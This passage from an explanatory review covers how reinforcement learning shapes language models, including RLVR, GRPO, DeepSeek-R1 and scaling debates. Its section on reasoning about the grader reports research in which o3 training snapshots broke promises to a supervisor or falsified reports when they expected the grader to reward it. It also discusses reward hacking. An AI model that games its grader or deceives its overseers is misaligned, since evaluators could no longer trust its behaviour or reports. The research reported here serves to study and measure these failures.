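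*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a different remedy, which is to treat the reward as uncertain. Suppose a request has two possible meanings, and 60% of users intend the first. A model that maximises average reward will always answer the first meaning. If it can give two answers and is scored on the better one, answering each meaning once satisfies every user. The paper generalises this by training on a distribution of possible rewards and scoring sets of answers. Its experiments include large-scale tests on reasoning, and the added diversity doesn't reduce expected reward. If this also holds for ordinary preference data, the loss of diversity comes from the usual objective rather than from the use of human judgements.

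### Does safety training make models reason worse?

InstructGPT's alignment tax appeared on short answers. Newer reasoning models write long chains of thought, so safety training has more to disrupt. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang, Hu and colleagues took a model that had already learned to reason at length and fine-tuned it to refuse harmful requests. It became safer, but its scores on reasoning tests fell. Training on brief refusals made the model safer than training on examples with a full chain of thought, but it also lowered the reasoning scores much more.

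A likely explanation is that short refusals teach the model to stop thinking early, even on harmless problems. If so, better examples should reduce the loss in reasoning, and they seem to. *STAR-1* (2025), by Wang, Tu and colleagues, used only 1,000 carefully filtered examples in which the model reasons about a safety policy before it answers. Safety scores improved by 40% on average across the models tested, and reasoning scores dropped by 1.1%.

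Both studies used supervised fine-tuning, so they don't measure the effect of RLHF. They do suggest that the tax depends more on what the training examples look like than on the goal of making a model safe.

### Reasoning about the grader

A capable model can also work out what its judge rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader can be any process that scores the model, whether a program or a reward model.

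Reward-seeking is easy to confuse with reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives an example of each without the other. A well-known game-playing agent that drove a boat in circles to collect points was reward hacking, but it had no concept of a reward. A model that considers faking test results, decides that a grader would catch it, and does the work properly is reward-seeking, even though it behaves exactly as the designers wanted.

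Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a reward-seeker and a well-intentioned model behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what the model believes. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents (memos, news articles, papers) in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Neither set described how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate. The researchers measured reward-seeking by how much more often the model used a style when the grader, rather than users, preferred it in the documents.

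The swap matters because when the documents described only one party's taste, models tended to act as if everyone else shared it, so the test could not show whose approval they were optimizing for.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The test correctly identified all three on short programming tasks. On three other sets of tasks, it failed to identify the version trained to please the user, which seemed to favour the grader slightly. The researchers attribute this to that version's weak training and gpt-oss-120b's existing tendency to favour the grader. That explanation is plausible, but the test is still not fully validated.

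They then applied it to four snapshots from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run trained capabilities and included no safety training, so these were not the models OpenAI released. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later snapshots favored the grader more strongly, while results for conflicts that did not involve the grader changed little. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, and the results were mixed on the other two.

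A second experiment was about honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish the task only by breaking the promise.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wants the task done | Broke it when the grader wants honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each condition, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite of what the grader preferred. The late snapshot was therefore more honest than the early one when it expected honesty to be rewarded, and far less honest when it expected dishonesty to be rewarded. Anyone who tested it only in the first condition would have concluded that training had made it more trustworthy. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

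Training on reward hacking strengthened the effect in open models. On one style choice, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

This evidence comes from reinforcement learning on automatically graded tasks, so it is not a finding about RLHF. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the coding tasks they tested, and say that a chat model trained with RLHF might be most attentive to rewards in conversation. Sycophancy is weak evidence of this, because a model can learn a habit of flattering people without representing a grader.

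The result may not carry over to other models either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) ran a version of the experiment on Olmo 3, whose developers have published snapshots from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. The effect may require more reinforcement learning than Olmo 3 had, or a more capable model. The o3 snapshots aren't public, so outsiders can't repeat the original test.

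A trick for one kind of problem earns rewards only on that kind, while reward-seeking, or reasoning about what the grader wants, can earn them on almost any kind. In the mathematical toy model of *Physics of RL*, more varied training therefore makes reward-seeking more likely to prevail over such tricks, even if the model being trained rarely reasoned that way at first.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tries to quantify such arguments. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they tested it on several reinforcement learning pipelines. The reweighting formula shows how such a pressure can make a trait more common even if nobody rewards the trait itself. If 1% of a model's answers involve thinking about the grader,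 and those answers earn 0.2 more reward than the rest, then ideal training with β at 0.1 raises their share to about 7%.

We don't yet know whether real training will end there. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several related motives that training could favour equally, and considers it far from certain that any of them will arise. One way to make them less likely is inoculation prompting, which involves telling the model during training that the behaviour about to be rewarded is allowed. The model can then earn the reward without going against its developers' instructions.

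## What changed when the reward came from checkable answers?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program to check the final answer, so a model gains no reward by sounding convincing. From late 2024, developers used it to train what they call reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering and solve many competition problems that earlier models could not.

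### Why train a model on its own attempts?

People publish proofs, programs and worked solutions, but seldom the failed attempts that came first. A model trained to predict this text gets many finished arguments but few examples of someone spotting a mistake, going back and trying another method. Developers can pay people to write out their thinking, but this is expensive, and Guo, Yang and colleagues suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what a model explores (*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, 2025). Yann Dubois, who co-leads a post-training team at OpenAI, thinks a model that only imitates people's answers will never outperform the people who wrote them (interview, The Transcript Desk, *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*).

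Imitation also leaves a model unprepared for its own mistakes. In supervised fine-tuning, the model predicts each token of a solution from the earlier tokens that the solution's author wrote, which are nearly always right. When it answers a question, the earlier tokens are its own. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and never recovers from an error, it will complete a 100-step solution correctly only 37% of the time. If it could repair half of its errors, the figure would be 61%. Reinforcement learning trains the model on text it wrote itself, mistakes included, so it may learn to repair them.

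The reward also applies to the chain of reasoning as a whole. Supervised fine-tuning penalises every departure from the example solution, even harmless ones, while a final-answer check gives full reward to a model that makes a mistake at step 12, corrects it at step 30 and finishes with the right number.

A model rewarded only for right answers has to find one before it can learn from it, so Dubois thinks starting with reinforcement learning alone would be very inefficient. He says open developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning to make right answers common enough to reward.

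### The same updates with a different reward

The name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open post-training recipe. The method keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function, which gives a reward only if the answer is right. The same formula for the ideal policy and the same algorithms therefore apply to both methods. *Tulu 3* used PPO, as OpenAI had for InstructGPT.

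| | RLHF | RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the reward | A network trained on people's comparisons | A program that compares the answer with a known one, or runs tests |
| Typical tasks | Conversation, writing, summarising | Mathematics, code, instructions with checkable constraints |
| Reward for a persuasive wrong answer | Often high | Usually none |
| Reward for a right answer with faulty steps | Depends on whether raters notice | Full |
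| Usual way to exploit it | Answers that the reward model overrates | Gaps in the check, such as weak code tests |

Josh McGrath, a post-training researcher at OpenAI, considers RLHF and RLVR two uses of policy gradients, a family of methods that make sampled answers more or less probable according to their reward. He says in Latent Space's *[State of Post-Training] From GPT-4.1 to 5.1* that they differ in their data and in how far developers can trust the reward signal. That trust determines how long training can usefully continue, because a policy trained too long against a reward model starts to exploit the reward model's errors, while a sound check of a numerical answer stays correct however long training lasts.

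### How GRPO works

Most open RLVR work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the expected reward, so it doesn't need to train a value function as PPO does.

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a problem and two are right. The program gives each right answer 1 and each wrong answer 0. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. The advantage of each answer is

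A = (reward − mean) / standard deviation,

which is +1.73 for the right answers and −0.58 for the wrong ones. The update then makes every token in the two right answers more probable and every token in the six wrong answers less probable, in proportion to these advantages. Clipping limits the change in each round, as in PPO, and developers can add a KL penalty.

The advantages depend on how many of the eight answers are right:

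| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training strongly reinforces a rare correct answer. But if all eight answers are wrong, each reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time produces eight wrong answers in 92% of groups. The model also learns nothing from problems it always solves. A popular variant called DAPO, which *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses, therefore keeps only groups that contain at least one right and one wrong answer.

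Some details of the formula matter less than the attention they have received suggests. Liu and colleagues proposed leaving out the division by the standard deviation. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) compared that version with the original and with one that divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, and found that all three performed about equally well.

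A more serious weakness is that every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If a right answer contains a pointless detour, training reinforces the detour along with the step that solved the problem. A right-or-wrong verdict also carries at most one bit of information, however long the answer, and less if the result is predictable. It carries 0.81 bits when the model succeeds a quarter of the time, and 0.08 bits when it succeeds 1% of the time. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that training on the longest chains of o1's era yielded less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. The method works on average because useful steps appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones, but it requires a great deal of sampling.

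### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1, the first well-known reasoning model. OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning had taught o1 to recognise and correct mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change its approach when one wasn't working. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, the earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%, with one attempt at each. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score to 83%.

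The gains were largest on problems that take many steps to solve. Accuracy rose from 60% to 95% on MATH and from 51% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It rose only from 88% to 91% on MMLU, which mostly tests knowledge and had less room for improvement.

Human judges strongly preferred o1-preview, an early version of o1, to GPT-4o for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some language tasks. InstructGPT's training, by contrast, made answers much more appealing across ordinary requests, with little sign of better reasoning.

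The comparison with GPT-4o is not controlled, because OpenAI did not disclose o1's starting model or exactly how it rewarded answers. Dubois has since said that OpenAI optimised o1-preview and o3 mainly for verifiable rewards. OpenAI chose not to train users' preferences into the chain of thought, so that it could monitor that text for signs of manipulation.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a much better test of RLVR because Guo and colleagues trained it directly from a base model, DeepSeek-V3 Base, without supervised fine-tuning or human preference data. They used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The reward gave equal weight to answering correctly and using the tags, and did not score the quality or length of the reasoning.

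At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Training lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million answers, compared with 256,000 for InstructGPT. The KL penalty was very weak (β = 0.001), and every 400 steps the researchers replaced the reference model with the latest policy, so the penalty did little to keep the model near its starting point.

Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% with majority voting. Some of the early gain may have come from learning to use the template, since an unsuitable template can make a base model look much worse than it is, but correct formatting alone can't solve an AIME problem.

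The answers also grew steadily longer, as the model spent hundreds to thousands of tokens exploring and checking its solutions. When the researchers raised the cap on answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, both accuracy and length jumped, which suggests that the lower cap had been limiting the model. During one algebra problem, an intermediate version interrupted its work with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back over its steps. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became more common in such passages.

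Smaller open models show a similar pattern. In *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), 80 rounds of training more than tripled the accuracy of DeepSeek-Math-7B, while its answers grew from about 300 tokens to over 1,200. But answers don't always grow steadily. According to research that Hu and colleagues survey, they first get shorter as the model picks up basic skills, then longer as it learns to plan and connect steps.

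Longer answers don't always contain better reasoning. *SimpleRL-Zoo* found that unstable training can make a model repeat itself until it reaches the length limit. One common version of GRPO also averages the loss over the tokens in each answer, so each token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens gets only a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong answer of 1,000. Liu and colleagues found that R1-Zero's wrong answers to MATH problems were notably longer on average than its right ones, partly because harder questions lead to both longer answers and more mistakes.

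### What R1 added back, and why

R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought, its reasoning was difficult to read, and it was weak at writing and general questions. Guo and colleagues therefore added several stages of training for the released model, DeepSeek-R1. The table shows results after each stage. Codeforces is a programming contest site, IF-Eval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and AlpacaEval estimates which answers people would prefer.

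| Model or stage | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | GPQA Diamond | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 1,444 | 75.8 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1, after thousands of example conversations | 59.0 | 1,534 | 66.1 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| + reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 74.0 | 1,687 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| + supervised fine-tuning on reasoning and general tasks | 78.1 | 1,746 | 71.2 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
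| + reinforcement learning with both kinds of reward | 79.8 | 2,029 | 71.5 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

RLVR added 15 points on the AIME and fewer than 6 on AlpacaEval. The final stage, which introduced preference rewards, added fewer than 2 points on the AIME and more than 25 on AlpacaEval. This is some of the clearest evidence that the two kinds of reward improve different things. But the final stage also included checkable problems, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the two, and those problems may explain the higher Codeforces rating.

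Making the model more pleasant to use lowered its scores on some benchmarks. R1 still scored below R1-Zero on GPQA Diamond, and it scored 78.8% on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, compared with 88.1% for R1-Zero. The researchers also rewarded R1 for keeping its chain of thought in one language. They found that this slightly reduced its performance, but kept the reward because people prefer readable reasoning.

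The preference rewards were not RLHF in the strict sense, because a model judged the answers instead of people. The reward model for helpfulness learned from 66,000 pairs of answers, and DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the order randomised. The judging prompt came from Arena-Hard, a test of user preference, so R1's rise from 75.6 to 92.3 on that test may partly reflect training towards a similar judge. The helpfulness reward applied only to the summary that users read, to interfere less with the reasoning, while a separate safety reward covered the whole response.

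Guo and colleagues used preference rewards for only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because longer training led to reward hacking. For the same reason, they refused to use learned reward models for reasoning problems. R1-Zero, by contrast, had trained against its checker for 10,400 steps. Developers can train longer with a reward they can trust, which explains why the method spread first in mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked.

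### Combining the two rewards in 2026

By 2026, developers were applying the same algorithms to work that no program can fully check. Dubois, whose team helped build GPT-5.5, says in the interview from The Transcript Desk that OpenAI used the tools it had developed for verifiable rewards to train for usefulness in real tasks. He describes rewards as a continuum, from tasks where an answer is simply right or wrong to tasks where nobody can define a perfect answer but a judge can say which of two is better.

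Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) illustrates the scale of this training. Xiaomi mixed many kinds of task in a single run and put more resources into grading, to give the model more detailed feedback than a single verdict. Each step used 1,568 prompts with 16 answers each, at roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens per answer. Ten steps involve about as many answers as InstructGPT's whole reinforcement learning run. This training cost $2.6 million in total for the larger of the two models.

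Rewards can also discourage unnecessary thinking. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes training that rewards correct answers and penalises thinking time. On tests such as the AIME, the model first improved by thinking for longer, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its solutions again to solve more. Combining rewards is good for products, but it makes it hard to tell from new models what any one reward contributes.

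### How much of the gain is longer thinking?

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord argues that most of the improvement from reinforcement learning on checkable answers comes from longer chains of thought. He compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it was probably trained from. The reasoning model's accuracy rises steadily as it uses more tokens, so Ord could estimate its accuracy at the older model's token count. Any lead at that length comes from using the same number of tokens better. The rest of the lead comes from longer chains, which are up to 30 times as long on the hardest MATH problems (level 5).

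| Test | Gain from better use of the same tokens | Gain from longer chains | Share from longer chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The older Claude was already an aligned model, so these figures measure what reasoning training added to earlier post-training, not the full gap between a base model and a reasoning model. Ord also had to assume which model Anthropic started from.

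Training contributed more to the MATH gain than the 6 points in the split suggest because, as Ord acknowledges, reinforcement learning also taught the model to make good use of a chain 30 times as long. Telling the older model to write more would probably not have produced the other 28 points. The split matters mainly for cost, because a developer pays for training once but for long answers every time someone asks a question.

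Hu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models improve on their base models through longer contexts rather than deeper computation on each token. They cite work showing that both make effective use of about the same number of layers.

### Does more reinforcement learning keep helping?

Ord's more contested claim is that reinforcement learning compute must grow 10,000-fold to match the benefit of a 100-fold increase in thinking. He starts from two charts in OpenAI's o1 announcement, each covering about a 100-fold increase in compute. AIME accuracy rises from about 20% to 80% with more thinking, but from about 33% to 66% with more training. The training line is roughly half as steep on a logarithmic scale, so the same improvement takes twice as many factors of ten.

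Taken literally, those readings give about 4,300-fold, so the estimate is rough. But o3's training curve fits the larger figure, since accuracy on a version of the AIME rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. Ord also finds that o3, which used about ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as o1, needs about a third as many tokens to reach the same score.

Poor returns mattered little while reinforcement learning used far less compute than pretraining. If it uses 1% as much, a tenfold increase raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.10 times that of pretraining. Once the two use the same amount, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5, from 2 to 11 times the compute of pretraining. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used only 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. But Ord thinks xAI was already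 using about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining with Grok 4 in July 2025, and he expected the gains that needed little extra compute to end soon.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the 10,000-fold figure depends on slopes estimated from a few data points, and that better algorithms can change those slopes. ScaleRL, a newer training recipe, had more than twice the slope of GRPO on comparable tests, though with far less compute than o1 or o3. If the slope also doubled for the largest models, 100-fold more training would improve performance as much as 100-fold more thinking.

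Epoch AI also doubts that long answers will stay expensive. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. Even with a higher price per token, the total cost fell by about two-thirds. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a fixed level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year. It agrees with Ord that gains from reinforcement learning come largely through longer chains of reasoning, and that extra thinking is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks a model can already solve. But it adds that reinforcement learning has enabled models to solve some tasks that no amount of thinking could have solved before.

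ScaleRL comes from Khatri and colleagues, who spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor) on studying how reinforcement learning scales. They found that accuracy follows an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / [1 + (C_mid/C)^B].

Here C is the compute used, R₀ the starting accuracy, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute needed to reach half the total gain, and B the steepness of the curve. Suppose R₀ is 25%, A is 61%, B is 1 and C_mid is 2,000 GPU-hours. Accuracy is then 43% after 2,000 hours, 54% after 8,000 and 59% after 32,000. The second fourfold increase in compute adds less than half as much accuracy as the first.

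The researchers fitted this curve to the first half of a 100,000-hour run and closely predicted the rest. The ceiling depended partly on the training recipe. Using more precise arithmetic in the last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%, because the system that generated the answers and the one that updated the weights had been calculating slightly different probabilities. Larger models also had higher ceilings. So a training run may level off because the model has reached its limit or because the recipe is poor.

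Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) later tested such forecasts in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They fitted an S-curve and a straight line on a logarithmic scale to the first 200 steps of training, then continued training to step 350, nearly twice the compute. One run stayed closer to the straight line, while another, which included coding problems, began to level off. Predictions were reliable in mathematics but less so in coding and planning. Since some forecasts were already less reliable at nearly twice the compute, there is reason for caution about forecasts for 10,000 times the compute, whether they follow Ord's pessimism or the smooth gains that Meta reports for Muse Spark.

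*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the optimal model size for a given amount of reinforcement learning compute follows a power law, as do settings such as the learning rate. In experiments with chess, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that a model's pretraining loss strongly predicted its accuracy after reinforcement learning, and predicted it better than accuracy before. A stronger base model may therefore have advantages that appear only once reinforcement learning begins.

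### Why GPT-5 needed less training compute than GPT-4.5

Each earlier generation of GPT used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Epoch AI explains that reasoning training allowed developers to reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training performs as well as one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the old post-training.

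These outside estimates cover only the final training run, and the saving varies between tests. OpenAI's total spending on research compute, including experiments, probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the compute for experiments and enough good training tasks, and faced pressure from competitors such as Anthropic. OpenAI therefore pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model.

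Epoch AI judged that tripling post-training compute had become at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. Ord was much less optimistic, with figures implying that tripling reinforcement learning compute is only about as useful as a 1.4-fold increase in pretraining. They may disagree partly because Epoch AI was describing the first gains from a new method, while Ord was asking what further scaling would bring. Both expected the favorable returns to be temporary. Because post-training was growing much faster than pretraining, Epoch AI expected it to dominate training compute in little more than a year, and predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

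## Does reinforcement learning add abilities the base model lacked?

Nearly all the research on this question concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), mostly in open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so it applies to RLHF only by analogy. Both methods work by making high-scoring answers more common among those the model already samples, so a limit that comes from sampling should apply to both. A case in which RLVR taught a model something new would be much weaker evidence about RLHF, because a reward for pleasing people may never single out the right answer.

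### Where the base model catches up

In April 2025, Yue and colleagues made the best-known case for elicitation in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, before and after RLVR. For mathematics, they tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, 14B and 32B, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six benchmarks, ranging from GSM8K's grade-school problems to the 2024 AIME. Each model got 128 attempts per problem on the easier benchmarks and up to 1,024 on the harder ones. The base models' prompts included no worked examples, which, if anything, favoured the trained models.

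The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then passed them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Models trained with two other recipes, Oat-Zero and DAPO, started with a lead of up to almost 30 points on the AIME but still fell behind. Results in coding and visual reasoning followed the same pattern, although the starting models there had already had some post-training.

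Comparing which problems each model solved is more informative than comparing their averages. Of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a block of about 50 coding problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model had missed, but failed on four that the starting model had solved.

Yue and colleagues also followed a single GRPO run that trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems. They tested the model on those problems, on 821 new ones from the same collection, and on 500 from MATH.

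| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

By the end of training, the model solved about 43 fewer of the new problems in 256 attempts than it had at the start, while its accuracy on a single attempt had almost tripled. The trained model doesn't always fall behind the base model at 256 attempts, though. On MATH, it was slightly ahead after 150 steps, and versions trained with five other algorithms were ahead by between one and six problems out of 500. Throughout the table, very large gains in pass@1 came with almost no gain in coverage.

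Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that the base model already contains all the trained model's reasoning paths. Part of their evidence is perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. The base model gave the trained model's solutions about the same perplexity as its own most typical ones. But they ran this check on only two problems, with 16 solutions from each model, which is weak support for a claim about all reasoning paths.

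After distillation, in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's long solutions, it beat the base model at every number of attempts. Pass@k can therefore show an expansion in ability, so the flat results for RLVR are not just a quirk of the measure.

### Did the base model just guess?

Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k even when the answers are numbers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 tries. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that such luck is why base models appear to catch up.

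A stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. There were too many solutions for people to read, so an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged them, and its reliability was checked by hand. By this measure, Qwen2.5-32B scored lower than the version trained with DAPO at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

Wen and colleagues also explain why a reward for the answer alone should improve the reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's chains of thought are sound, and that sound ones reach the right answer 90% of the time and unsound ones 10%. The average reward is

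0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26,

with a standard deviation of 0.44. Under GRPO, a sound chain then has an average advantage of (0.9 − 0.26) / 0.44, or about +1.5, and an unsound one has (0.1 − 0.26) / 0.44, or about −0.4. Training favours sound reasoning even though the checker never reads it. This is a result about how often the model reasons soundly, however, and someone who thinks RLVR only elicits existing ability can accept it in full.

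Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and removed 12 of the 30 AIME problems, mostly ones the base model could occasionally answer without working. The curves looked much the same. They also read the solutions to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the base model had one for 5 of 6 clear cases, and the trained model for 4 of 6.

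Luck therefore accounts for some of the base model's late successes but probably not most of them. The hand-checked samples are too small to rule out the gap that Wen and colleagues found over many more solutions. However, an automatic judge may grade a base model's sketchy working more harshly than a trained model's full explanations, which would exaggerate the gap.

Results on coding conflict, although coding ought to settle the question because a program is very unlikely to pass a good set of tests by accident. Yue and colleagues found that the starting models caught up in coding too, whereas Wen and colleagues cite another team whose trained model kept its lead on recent coding problems.

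### What longer training adds

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training could take a model beyond the abilities it started with. NVIDIA researchers tried this with Prolonged Reinforcement Learning (ProRL). Their 2025 report, *Scaling Up RL*, describes some 16,000 GPU-hours of training on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, coding, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. When progress stalled, the researchers replaced the reference model with the latest policy, as DeepSeek had done with R1-Zero. Average pass@1 rose by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

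ProRL started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned to reason at length by imitating R1. It therefore measures what RLVR adds to a model that has already had substantial post-training, not to a base model.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, a team that included several NVIDIA researchers, compared ProRL's models with that starting point using between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question. They sorted 3,404 questions according to which model ever produced a correct answer. For the second version of ProRL, the results were:

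| | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both models succeeded | 2,388 |
| Only the starting model succeeded | 175 |
| Only ProRL succeeded | 48 |
| Neither succeeded | 793 |

Some of these changes are due to chance. If a question has a 1 in 8,192 chance of success per attempt, a model given 8,192 attempts has a 63% chance of solving it at least once. In nearly half of all comparisons between two identical models, one would solve the question and the other would not. Chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, but losses here were 3.6 times as common as gains.

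The results vary widely by task. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL solved 96% of the questions at the first attempt and the starting model solved 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% at the first attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL solved 30% and the starting model 40%. On three other kinds of puzzle, ProRL stayed ahead up to the largest number of attempts that Wu and colleagues show. These three are the best evidence that prolonged training expanded what the model could do.

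The mathematics tests had little room for such gains because ProRL's starting model already solved about 91% of the questions at least once. Only 9 of the 48 new successes were in mathematics. Larger models gained and lost fewer questions. One model with 14 billion parameters gained 8 and lost 23.

Some loss of coverage seems to come from the training method rather than the training problems. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with supervised fine-tuning and with DAPO, a reinforcement learning method. On Minerva, DAPO led by 41% to 36% with one attempt, but supervised fine-tuning led by 67% to 55% with 256 attempts. Across six tests, supervised fine-tuning never reduced the number of questions the model could solve, while DAPO reduced it on four.

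NVIDIA still says ProRL showed that more steps of reinforcement learning can expand a model's reasoning boundaries, though the company has since developed a successor, BroRL, to address plateaus in long training. The results in *The Invisible Leash* are compatible with that claim, because ProRL did expand the boundary in some places, although it contracted the boundary in more.

### Teaching a model to combine what it knows

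*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes how Yuan and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine steps it can already carry out separately. They taught a model individual functions, such as f and g, but withheld the combination f(g(x)). The model then learned the combination through reinforcement learning, and the skill carried over to new settings. This result is hard to explain as simple reweighting of familiar solutions.

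Qu asked when this works, using two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any tens. Applying F and then G to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. Each problem required a sequence of two to four operations that included both F and G. Qu fine-tuned three small models on different mixtures of examples, then trained each with GRPO, which gave a reward only if every intermediate string was right. The table shows pass@64 on 150 new problems, before and after reinforcement learning.

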